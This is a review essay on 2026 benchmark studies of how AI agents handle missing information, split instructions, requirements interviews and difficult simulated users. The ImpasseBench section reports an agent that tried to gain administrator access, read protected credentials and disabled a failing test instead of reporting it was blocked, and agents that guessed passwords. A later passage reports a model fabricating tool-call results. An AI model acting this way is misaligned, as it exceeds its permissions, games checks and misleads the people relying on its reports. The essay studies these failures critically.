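An answer helps less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much less in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published in May. They took 84 of the altered tasks from Pu and colleagues, removed the tool for asking questions, and supplied the missing fact themselves in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the number of actions the same model usually needed with full instructions.

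Their reasoning starts from commitment, C(t), which is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an answer at the start would raise the agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the agent's actions so far depend on the missing fact, an answer now can add at most 20. The researchers expected answers about the goal to lose value fastest, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. They expected answers about a missing input, such as the location of some data, to lose value more slowly, because the agent can search for it in the meantime.

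The table gives pass@3 for the main comparisons, averaged over GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tool-use rows also include DeepSeek V3.2.

| Tasks and missing fact | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Programming, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
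| Programming, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Programming, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Office work, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

In tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal restored almost all of the lost performance when it came 10% of the way through, but did not help at 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, though, so the 10% mark comes after the first or second action. The result is also based on only 18 combinations of model and task.

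In programming, by contrast, being told the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when the agent was 90% of the way through the task. This may be because code is often easy to change, whereas the formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work. The samples are small here too, and agents appeared to do better with several of the early answers than with full instructions, so differences of ten points mean little.

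These figures don't support the paper's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In programming, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all helped. The clearest evidence for the claim comes from tool-use tasks with missing input, where success was 25% when the answer came 90% of the way through the task and 33% with no answer. That difference is about two of the 28 combinations tested.

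HiL-Bench found that agents miss most gaps if they can't explore first, which is in some tension with asking early. But exploring often commits an agent to very little. In the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues found no wasted actions before the 10% mark and 9.6% by the 30% mark, because the agent has to open a browser and find the right folder whatever the user wants. In tool use, however, 38.4% of actions were already wasted at the 10% mark. It seems sensible for an agent to read enough to find the gaps, then ask before it starts building, though the study did not test that policy.

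### When agents chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues gave three models the ask_user tool for 100 office-work sessions each to see when agents ask on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three prompts included the warning about missing information that Pu and colleagues used, so we shouldn't expect the same rates from an agent without it.

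The researchers conclude that no model asks about goals early enough. That may be right, but the office tasks don't support it, because models succeeded at them so rarely that an answer about the goal made no measurable difference at any point.

Ask rates vary widely between studies. On a larger set of tasks from the same office-work test, with the same warning, Pu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but Sonnet 4.5's rate was 79% in this one and 23% in the other, so the rate can't be a fixed trait of the model. The choice of tasks and the harness could each have contributed to the difference.

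### Agents that know they are blocked

Sometimes an agent needs a person to take an action rather than provide information. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop* with ImpasseBench, which takes solvable programming tasks and breaks the environment around them. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only an administrator could change. By its fifth step, its edit had failed, and it had checked who owned the folder and tried unsuccessfully to change the permissions. Instead of reporting this, it tried to gain administrator access, tried to read protected credentials and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

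For each type of obstacle, the researchers wrote rules for when an agent has enough evidence that it needs outside help. They then compared what eight models did before and after that point. When the obstacle was permanent, 98.6% of runs reached that point, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet a third of all runs continued until they had used all 80 steps. Every unsafe action the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had enough evidence.

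Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never ran out of steps, while Kimi K2.5 did in 87% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 90%. Even when evidence appears in an agent's log, the model may not have understood it.

However, one experiment suggests that many models could use the evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an escalate_to_human tool and an instruction to use it for permanent obstacles. The agents took just as long to gather the evidence, but the share that ran out of steps fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. The share of runs with unsafe actions after the evidence had been gathered fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents could already stop and report unverified work without the tool, so the improvement probably came from the explicit permission to hand the problem over.

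This permission can also lead agents to give up too early. In ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts, the agent asked for help and submitted no work. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked too rarely, using the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it was permanently blocked. On a separate set of tasks, the harness reminded Qwen of the evidence whenever a telling pattern of failures appeared, and its requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. Because a script then removed the obstacle, the share of those tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

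The requests for help were mostly clear about the obstacle and what the agent needed. But a language model used as a judge rated 35.7% of them as not fully describing the agent's progress, such as what it had already changed or tested. If the obstacle was a folder's permissions, for example, someone who fixed them would still have to work out what was left to do.

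## Conversations in which the instructions arrive in pieces

An agent in HiL-Bench learns a hidden fact only if it asks, but people often volunteer details as they think of them. The client who wants stock reports might mention spreadsheets in her second message and the ban on downloads in her fifth. An assistant could serve her well just by waiting and keeping track of what she says, yet language models do worse when an instruction arrives in pieces than when they get it all at once.

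The newest measurements come from September 2026. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 tasks, once with complete instructions and once with the instructions split over several messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop.

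### One problem in five messages

The design comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce. They took complete instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces, which they call shards. One maths problem is about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. How long will he need to have 60? The pieces run roughly as follows:

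1. How long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but eight melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. After the fourth message, before the melting is mentioned, dividing 60 by 20 gives a seemingly complete answer of three hours. A model that gives this answer has to retract it after the next message.

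GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, so a question about melting could bring out the piece about melting early. Its prompt describes the user as lazy and includes an instruction to be brief. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. If the assistant gives several answers during the conversation, the best one counts. This scoring is generous, because a model given the complete instruction gets only one attempt.

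### What the pieces cost

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on about 600 instructions, ten times in each condition. They reported an overall fall of about 25 points, from 90% to 65%. Their detailed results look worse. The table averages the 15 models' results for the four kinds of task that have right or wrong answers.

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
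|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| Database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Calls to software tools | 90% | 89% | 51% |
| School maths | 87% | 86% | 60% |

Across these four tasks, the average fell from 84% to 49%. With two other tasks included, writing captions for tables and summarising documents, the models lost an average of 39% of their scores.

The middle column shows whether splitting up the instruction lost or garbled anything. The model gets the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message, so any such damage would lower these scores too. Across all six tasks, they were 95.1% of the scores for the original wording. The small models' scores dropped somewhat more, but much less than they did in conversation.

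Splitting a task over several messages doesn't always worsen the result. When ten German sentences arrived two at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated them about as well as when they got the whole text. Each new pair only adds to the translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

Newer models do somewhat better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

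The set-up explains part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 13.7 points and the roughly 28 points GPT-4o lost in the original study, so the gap overstates progress. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and set the models' randomness to zero. Under those conditions GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lost only 19 points, less than six more than Luna.

The loss also appears in speech. In *SCB* (2026), a spoken version of the test, four commercial voice systems scored 5.0 to 25.3 points lower when they heard the pieces one at a time than when they heard them all together.

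### Lower ability or less reliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some of the tasks, or that it can do them but often doesn't. Laban and colleagues separate the two by comparing the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. It might solve six of them in every run and the other four in none, in which case its aptitude is 60% and its unreliability is zero. Or it might solve nine of them, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its aptitude is then still 90%, but its unreliability is also 90%.

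The real results were closer to the case of nine solvable instructions. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures exaggerate the contrast when answers are either right or wrong. A model that solves an instruction in two to eight runs out of ten counts as completely unreliable on it, so almost any fall from near-perfect to middling success shows up mainly as unreliability. Even so, a model that has just failed in a conversation can often do the task, so it's worth starting again.

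Reducing the randomness of the model's output doesn't solve the problem. With randomness set to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points when the instructions were complete, but still about 30 when they arrived in pieces. Models aren't perfectly consistent even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early guess survives

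In one conversation that Laban and colleagues reproduce, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates the calories in each. Over the next five messages, the user explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal blueberry muffin has 450.

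The model adds the real pastries to its invented list as types E and F. It correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins, but gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two.

On maths and Python tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first offered an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The comparison leaves out the other tasks because models nearly always answered those straight away. The link between timing and score is only a correlation, and problems that lead models to guess early may be harder in other ways.

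Models also tend to patch an old answer when they should start over. On most tasks, their answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average only from 59.1% to 60.2%. Instructions to ask had a much larger effect on Codex in HiL-Bench, but asking is less useful here because the user will usually supply another piece anyway. The model mostly needs to hold off on answering, then revise its answer when more information arrives.

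### The user who never objects

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a misunderstanding between user and model. They think it's reasonable for a model to guess, because its training rewards helpfulness and people usually prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. A real person would probably object to a chocolate croissant on the list, but the simulated user just mentions the muffins, and the model carries on as if the user had approved its list. Laban and colleagues confirm that their simulated user rarely corrected anything.

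As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice for the assistant to answer. Another model writes a short list of rules to guide the mediator by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. It needed only five examples per type of task to write these rules.

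| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces | Pieces, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Rewriting recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, and a plain summary raised it to 54.7%.

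Users can do something similar by hand. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything it has been told, then pasting the result into a new conversation.

### Which explanation fits

The success of rewriting doesn't settle the argument, because rewriting both spells out what the user meant and removes the assistant's earlier guesses. One of Liu and colleagues' rules for the mediator is to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies.

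The two explanations make different predictions. If the problem is that the user doesn't object, an objection should fix it. Better training shouldn't be enough, because Liu and colleagues argue that the ambiguity lies in the conversation and that neither larger models nor training alone can remove it. If the problem is how models treat their own earlier answers, some of the loss should remain after the user objects, and training should help even if the user never does.

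Laban and colleagues ran a version in which the user does object. After the last piece, the user says that the earlier answers were wrong and restates everything in a list. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when the conversation started with such a list. GPT-4o-mini also recovered about half of its loss. The other half must come from something in the earlier conversation. This is an imperfect test of the objection theory, because a general complaint at the end may help less than saying "there is no croissant" right after the first reply. Researchers could check logs of deployed agents to see how often real users would say so.

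The evidence from training counts more clearly against Liu and colleagues. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models on maths problems given in pieces, then tested them with a simulated user who still never objected. The models recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it scored with all the pieces in one message. The user has supplied every fact by the last message, and training could hardly have recovered this much if the conversations were hopelessly ambiguous.

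The same experiment suggests that premature answers are only part of the problem. In the first stage, the model learned to hold back and ask for missing information, but this raised Llama's score only to 55.6%, partly because it now held back too often. The rest of the improvement came from a stage in which the model learned to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a single complete message. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, also reduced the loss in performance by training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. These models did better than baseline models that worked from the full history, even when they were given the full history themselves.

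Li and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own replies most directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of almost 19, which suggests that the model's earlier guesses didn't cause the whole loss. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

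That small average combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on Python. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. Some of these changes are due to chance, since models don't give identical answers each time. With five "Acknowledged" replies already in the conversation, a model may also be more likely to give the same reply a sixth time, which would lower the measured benefit.

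Still, most of the loss remained when the model had no earlier guesses to rely on and the user had nothing to correct, so neither explanation can be complete. Models also seem to have trouble combining facts scattered over several messages. The Python results fit this. Both the mediator and the "Acknowledged" test hide the model's earlier code, but only the mediator puts the user's facts together in one place. Scores rose by 8 to 30 points with the mediator and fell with "Acknowledged". When the facts stay scattered, the model's earlier code may be its best record of what the user wants, even if the code contains mistakes.

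## Requirements interviews with simulated clients

In the tests with split instructions, the user eventually supplies every fact, whether or not the model asks. In a requirements interview, the client describes the website she wants in a sentence and may not supply the rest unless the interviewer draws it out. ReqElicitGym, which Jin and colleagues released in February 2026, measures how much a language model can get from a simulated client. It is easier than HiL-Bench in one respect, because the model is told to ask questions and has no other work to do.

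### How the interviews work

The projects come from WebGen-Bench, a test in which models build websites from detailed instructions. For each of its 101 websites, three PhD students rewrote the instructions as a complete specification. They then wrote the short request a client might open with, which keeps the main functions but drops the details. Anything in the specification that is missing from the request counts as an implicit requirement. There are 632 of these, about six per website, in three groups of roughly equal size: interaction (what visitors can do), content (what the site shows) and visual style.

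The interviewer asks one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and can stop at any time. After each question, a language model acting as judge decides whether the question targets an implicit requirement that is still hidden, and passes its verdict to another model, which plays the client. The client reveals the requirement in one to three sentences if the question targets one, and reveals nothing otherwise. The judge can match each question to only one requirement, so an interviewer that stops after four questions finds at most four requirements.

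### Scoring a short interview

The main measure, coverage, is recall for the implicit requirements. The success rate of each question type is the precision of those questions.

The third measure, efficiency, gives more credit for useful questions that come early. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, use the same measure for questions about programming tasks. A question that finds something new on turn *i* earns this much:

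credit = 1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

The credit is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. Efficiency is the total credit divided by the most an interviewer could have earned in the same number of turns.

Suppose the client who wants stock reports has six implicit requirements, and the interviewer stops after five questions:

| Turn | Subject of the question | Type | Requirement found | Credit |
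|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who will use the site | Probing | None | 0 |
| 2 | How people look up a stock | Probing | Search by company name | 0.63 |
| 3 | Whether a "report" covers one stock or several | Clarifying | None | 0 |
| 4 | Which figures a report shows | Probing | Trading volume | 0.43 |
| 5 | Whether people can download reports | Probing | Download button | 0.39 |

Coverage is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Three of the four probing questions succeeded (75%), and the one clarifying question failed. Total credit is 1.45, and five perfect questions would total 2.95, so efficiency is 0.49. If the three useful questions had come first, efficiency would have been 0.72 with the same coverage. Like the timing measure in ClarEval, efficiency gives a perfect score to an interviewer that asks one good question and then stops.

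### What seven models found

Jin and colleagues ran every model twice, once asking its questions directly and once writing out its reasoning before each question.

| Model | Turns, direct | Coverage, direct | Efficiency, direct | Turns, reasoning | Coverage, reasoning | Efficiency, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 0.35 | 5.7 | 19% | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 0.33 | 5.5 | 20% | 0.55 |
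| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 0.24 | 4.5 | 20% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 0.09 | 8.1 | 11% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 14% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 0.11 | 6.9 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 0.19 | 5.9 | 7% | 0.28 |

The best interviewer found about two out of six requirements. GPT-5.2 used all 20 of its turns and found fewer than one on average. Writing out their reasoning made all the models more efficient but didn't reliably help them find more requirements. DeepSeek, for example, asked useful questions sooner but stopped after half as many turns and found far fewer requirements.

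Jin and colleagues also conclude that useful questions tend to come late. The evidence is clearest for GPT-5.2, whose direct efficiency is about what it would be if its few useful questions were spread randomly across its 20 turns. The evidence is weaker for the other models, because efficiency also drops when an interviewer finds very little.

No model found more than 1% of the requirements about visual style, though DeepSeek found nearly half of those about interaction and content. The models apparently didn't ask about colours or layout, since one question should often have found something. Style makes up about a third of the requirements, so an interviewer that never mentions it can't find much more than two thirds of them. It's debatable how much this matters, because coverage counts every requirement equally, even though a client can see the wrong background colour in the first draft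 and have it changed in a minute, while a missing function may take days to add.

Average coverage also varied by type of website, from 5% for online shops to 27% for dashboards, although there were only six dashboards.

### Probing and clarifying

Jin and colleagues use "clarifying" only for questions about what the client has already said, and "probing" for questions that look for new or more detailed information. In the invented interview, asking what the client meant by "reports" is clarifying, while asking about downloads is probing because she never mentioned them.

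All seven models asked many more probing questions than clarifying ones, and the probing questions elicited requirements more often. Without written reasoning, 22% to 51% of probing questions elicited a requirement, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 29% of clarifying questions. With written reasoning, the ranges were 41% to 68% for probing questions and 9% to 42% for clarifying questions.

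Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to ask precise clarifying questions, but the test is poorly suited to showing that. It hides details that the client left out, which are what probing questions are meant to uncover. It also doesn't penalize misunderstanding the client, so a question that catches a wrong interpretation scores nothing unless it also reveals a hidden requirement. The judge is instructed to check a question against the hidden requirements "if probe", with no mention of doing so for clarifying questions. The two categories also overlap. For example, "How should the search work?" asks about a word the client used and also asks for more detail.

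The success rates seem inconsistent with the coverage figures. Claude Opus 4.5 asked about six questions per interview, nearly all of them probing, and 51% of its probing questions reportedly succeeded. At that rate it should have found two or three requirements out of six, yet its reported coverage is 8%. The counts of questions by type also include fewer than half of the turns in the main results. It's reasonable to believe that probing found more in this test, but not to rely on the exact rates.

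### Checking the client and the judge

To validate the simulation, Jin and colleagues replayed interviewers' questions from 33 transcripts, with 555 interviewer turns, about software for a hair and nail salon and a chain of ski resorts. They compared what the simulated client revealed with what the real interviewee had revealed, and found substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). The simulated client revealed too much at a rate of 8% and too little at a rate of 13%. The judge's agreement with human experts on which questions were relevant was 0.72. It missed 9% of the relevant questions and never accepted an irrelevant one.

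The simulated client's validation score overstates how reliably it answers questions in the real test. In the validation, the client was given human labels for whether each question was relevant, but in the real test it relies on the judge for this, so an error by either one can leave a question unanswered. If their errors are independent, about a fifth of the questions that deserve an answer don't get one.

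Neither set of transcripts is about an ordinary website like those in the test. People wrote all the questions, so the validation doesn't show how well the judge handles a language model's phrasing. The "real users" were probably playing a part, because both scenarios come from research on teaching interview skills through role-play.

### An interviewer with a checklist

An experienced analyst knows before an interview that websites usually need decisions about logging in, searching and layout, and she works through them. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) presents OntoAgent, an interviewer that gets this knowledge from an "experience ontology", a tree with three levels. The top level consists of interaction, content and style, which the researchers chose themselves. The second level contains functions such as search, and the third contains details to settle, such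 as filters and sorting rules, each with a suggested question.

A language model builds the lower levels of the tree from descriptions of other websites, five for each type of site, and merges similar items to limit the tree's size. The experience doesn't come from interviews, despite the name.

OntoAgent first ranks the branches by how closely they relate to the client's request. Before each question, it reorders the remaining details based on the conversation so far and picks one to ask about. If the client says she doesn't need accounts, it drops everything under login. If several questions about a branch such as style reveal nothing, it asks whether she has any other wishes there and drops the branch if she doesn't.

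The table compares OntoAgent with other ways of prompting GPT-5.1 on the same 101 websites.

| Interviewer | Coverage | Efficiency | Style requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 13% | 0.09 | under 1% |
| Long prompt with interview guidelines | 38% | 0.09 | 5% |
| Short prompt to act as a professional interviewer | 39% | 0.49 | 9% |
| Prompts based on common interviewer mistakes | 52% | 0.48 | 17% |
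| OntoAgent | 69% | 0.59 | 55% |

OntoAgent gained 56 points over free chat, but better prompts alone gained up to 39. So the low scores from February say as much about the prompt as about the models. (The free-chat breakdown by type of requirement is identical to the one for GPT-5.2 in the February study, so that row may belong to a different model.)

Compared with the best prompt, nearly all of OntoAgent's advantage is in style. It found 74% of interaction requirements, against 70% for the prompt, and 64% of content requirements, against 65%. This makes sense, since the tree it uses as a checklist has a branch for style, which forces it to bring style up. But the top of the tree uses the same three categories as the test's answer key, and the rest is filled in from descriptions in WebGen-Bench's training set. The researchers excluded the test websites, so the tree doesn't contain the answers,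 but it still matches the test closely, and the gain could be much smaller for a project unlike anything in the tree. In a small trial with the salon and ski scenarios, six people with software backgrounds rated OntoAgent above the three prompted interviewers, but Jin and colleagues didn't report how many requirements it found there.

With the checklist, the choice of model made little difference. Six other models reached 55% to 68%. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 8%, the lowest score in free chat, to 63%, while DeepSeek V3.2 went from first place to last with 55%. The models could evidently word good questions once they knew what to ask about.

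*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from structure. Models interviewed simulated clients who knew little about software, then wrote a specification for each of 37 websites. The paper's system divides each project into a tree of small decisions and mostly asks the client to choose between options or rank them, though she can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67% of the client's requirements, compared with 50% after free conversation. User experience design was again the weakest area.

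Free conversation could produce worse results than no conversation. Specifications written after a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 57% of the requirements, while Claude Code met 60% without asking anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 36% after a conversation, while Google's coding tool met 46% without one. A specification can also meet requirements through good guesses, which coverage in ReqElicitGym doesn't count, so an interview is worth the client's time only if it does better than the model's own assumptions.

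### Later models

All the interviewers in ReqElicitGym and the OntoAgent study date from January 2026 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models comes from related tests, which mostly measure whether the models ask questions at all.

*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 101 websites from WebGen-Bench and let the agent decide at each step whether to question the client, write code, inspect the site or submit it. Seven of the nine models averaged fewer than 0.2 questions per website. Qwen3.6-Plus, which completed the most work, asked about one question per hundred websites, and its sites met only 39% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. In November, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reported that seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11% of incomplete requests that people had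 sent to a commercial assistant.

The most recent efficiency scores are for programming. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in October on 419 tasks from ClarifyCodeBench, each with one to three missing facts. When simply told to ask a question or write the code, GPT-5.5 found 15% of the missing facts (efficiency 0.16), Grok 4.5 found 16% (0.17) and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 32% (0.34). CONTRA's method has the model list many possible questions, then write programs for two plausible answers to each. It discards a question if both answers lead to programs that behave the same. With this method, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 each found 37% of the missing facts, and Gemini found 44%.

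These models ran at low reasoning effort and are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.5 has about half the leader's score in the December HiL-Bench ranking, so the latest models may well interview better than any of these figures suggest.

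## Simulated people who are difficult, evasive or dishonest

The simulated client in ReqElicitGym answers every relevant question politely and truthfully. Real clients sometimes wander off the subject, lose their temper or send half-finished messages, and a few lie. Researchers have simulated all of these habits, though the simulations may not closely resemble real people. They have studied honest but difficult people much more thoroughly than people who mislead.

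### Difficult but honest customers

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates a customer who can be difficult in four ways. The customer may ask for something the agent can't do, such as book a window seat with a tool that has no seat selection. They may chat about unrelated things and complain if the agent ignores them. They may get angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and stay sarcastic for the rest of the conversation. Or they may send fragments such as "Book train, 2" or "I want to res".

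Whatever the habit, the simulated customer still supplies every fact the agent needs, because a language model tracks what he has mentioned and makes him give the rest before he leaves. The test therefore measures whether agents can do the job when the facts are mixed with other things, and gives little evidence of whether they ask for missing facts.

The study, published in September 2025, used 89 tasks from MultiWOZ (booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains) and 157 from τ-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop). A run succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one exactly. The averages below cover GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 70B.

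| Customer | Bookings, average | Bookings, GPT-4.1-mini | Airline and shop, average | Airline and shop, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 92.7% | 29.7% | 45.5% |
| Asks for impossible things | 54.1% | 89.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Digresses | 46.6% | 89.3% | 22.7% | 39.5% |
| Impatient | 55.1% | 90.7% | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Sends fragments | 49.5% | 88.2% | 27.8% | 45.4% |

On average, digressions lowered the agents' success the most in both tests. Shim and colleagues report a 29% drop relative to success with a cooperative customer, but weak models account for much of that. GPT-4.1-nano completed only 24% of the bookings even when the customer cooperated, so its fall to 10% counts as a loss of more than half. It responded badly to small talk, which led to complaints that used up the 30 steps it had for the task.

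Angry customers did less harm, though they made all the models apologise far more often, which also used up steps. Impossible requests led some agents to reread the same tool documentation repeatedly, apparently looking for a function that didn't exist, while Qwen3 235B made up results for tool calls it had never made. Fragmentary messages led agents to invent the names of input fields, but almost only in the booking test, where they had to look up the documentation themselves.

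GPT-4.1-mini handled any one habit well but did less well when a customer had two. When the customer both digressed and sent fragments, its success rate on bookings fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. On the airline and shop tasks, digression combined with impatience hurt it most, lowering its success rate from 45.5% to 33.8%.

The researchers left out eight airline and shop tasks in which the right answer is to transfer the customer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers far too often. These transfers count as failures in this test, though transferring some abusive callers is reasonable.

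Training on conversations with difficult customers helps a model handle them. Shim and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It completed 91.6% of bookings for cooperative customers, 61.2% for those who made impossible requests and 73.0% for those who sent message fragments. When the training included difficult customers, these rates rose to 93.5%, 85.7% and 78.4%. A company that trains an agent only on its smoothest conversations will probably overestimate how well it handles difficult ones.

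### Noisy users and noisy tools

More recent models have the same weakness. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 by adding two kinds of noise to existing tests. Noisy users give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, change the subject or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Noisy tools crash, return partial or false results, or bury the useful part in irrelevant text.

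A language model writes the noise. The researchers adjusted its instructions until the noise disrupted OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving each task solvable, then used the same instructions to test every model. The table averages the results across these models, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without extended reasoning.

| Test | No noise | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
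| τ²-bench (customer service) | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench (a second test of conversational agents) | 41% | 33% | 32% |

On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% with a noisy user and to 61% with noisy tools. On VitaBench, it fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to noisy tools than to noisy users. The difference is clear on τ²-bench but slight on VitaBench. They suggest that their simulated user may be harder to control than a tool. It may also matter that an agent can ask a confusing customer what she meant but can't ask a database to clarify a bad result. The noisy-tool scores don't measure gullibility, because they combine tools that return false information with tools that merely crash. An agent that trusts a false record has a different problem from one that gets no record, and it would have the same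 problem with conflicting documents.

### An underwriter who says little

Some people are difficult only because they answer exactly what they're asked. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNDERWRITE, a test in which an AI assistant helps such a person, an underwriter who decides which businesses an insurer should cover and on what terms. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter, who has the application in front of her but gives at most two facts per reply. Without that limit, GPT-4.1 tended to tell the assistant everything at once. If the underwriter can't answer a question, she says "I do not know".

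The assistant also has to work with nine database tables, some of which are outdated versions of others, and several overlapping tools. Professional underwriters checked the tasks and the simulated colleague for realism. Dsouza and colleagues presented the results in May 2026, and the table shows results for six of the 13 models.

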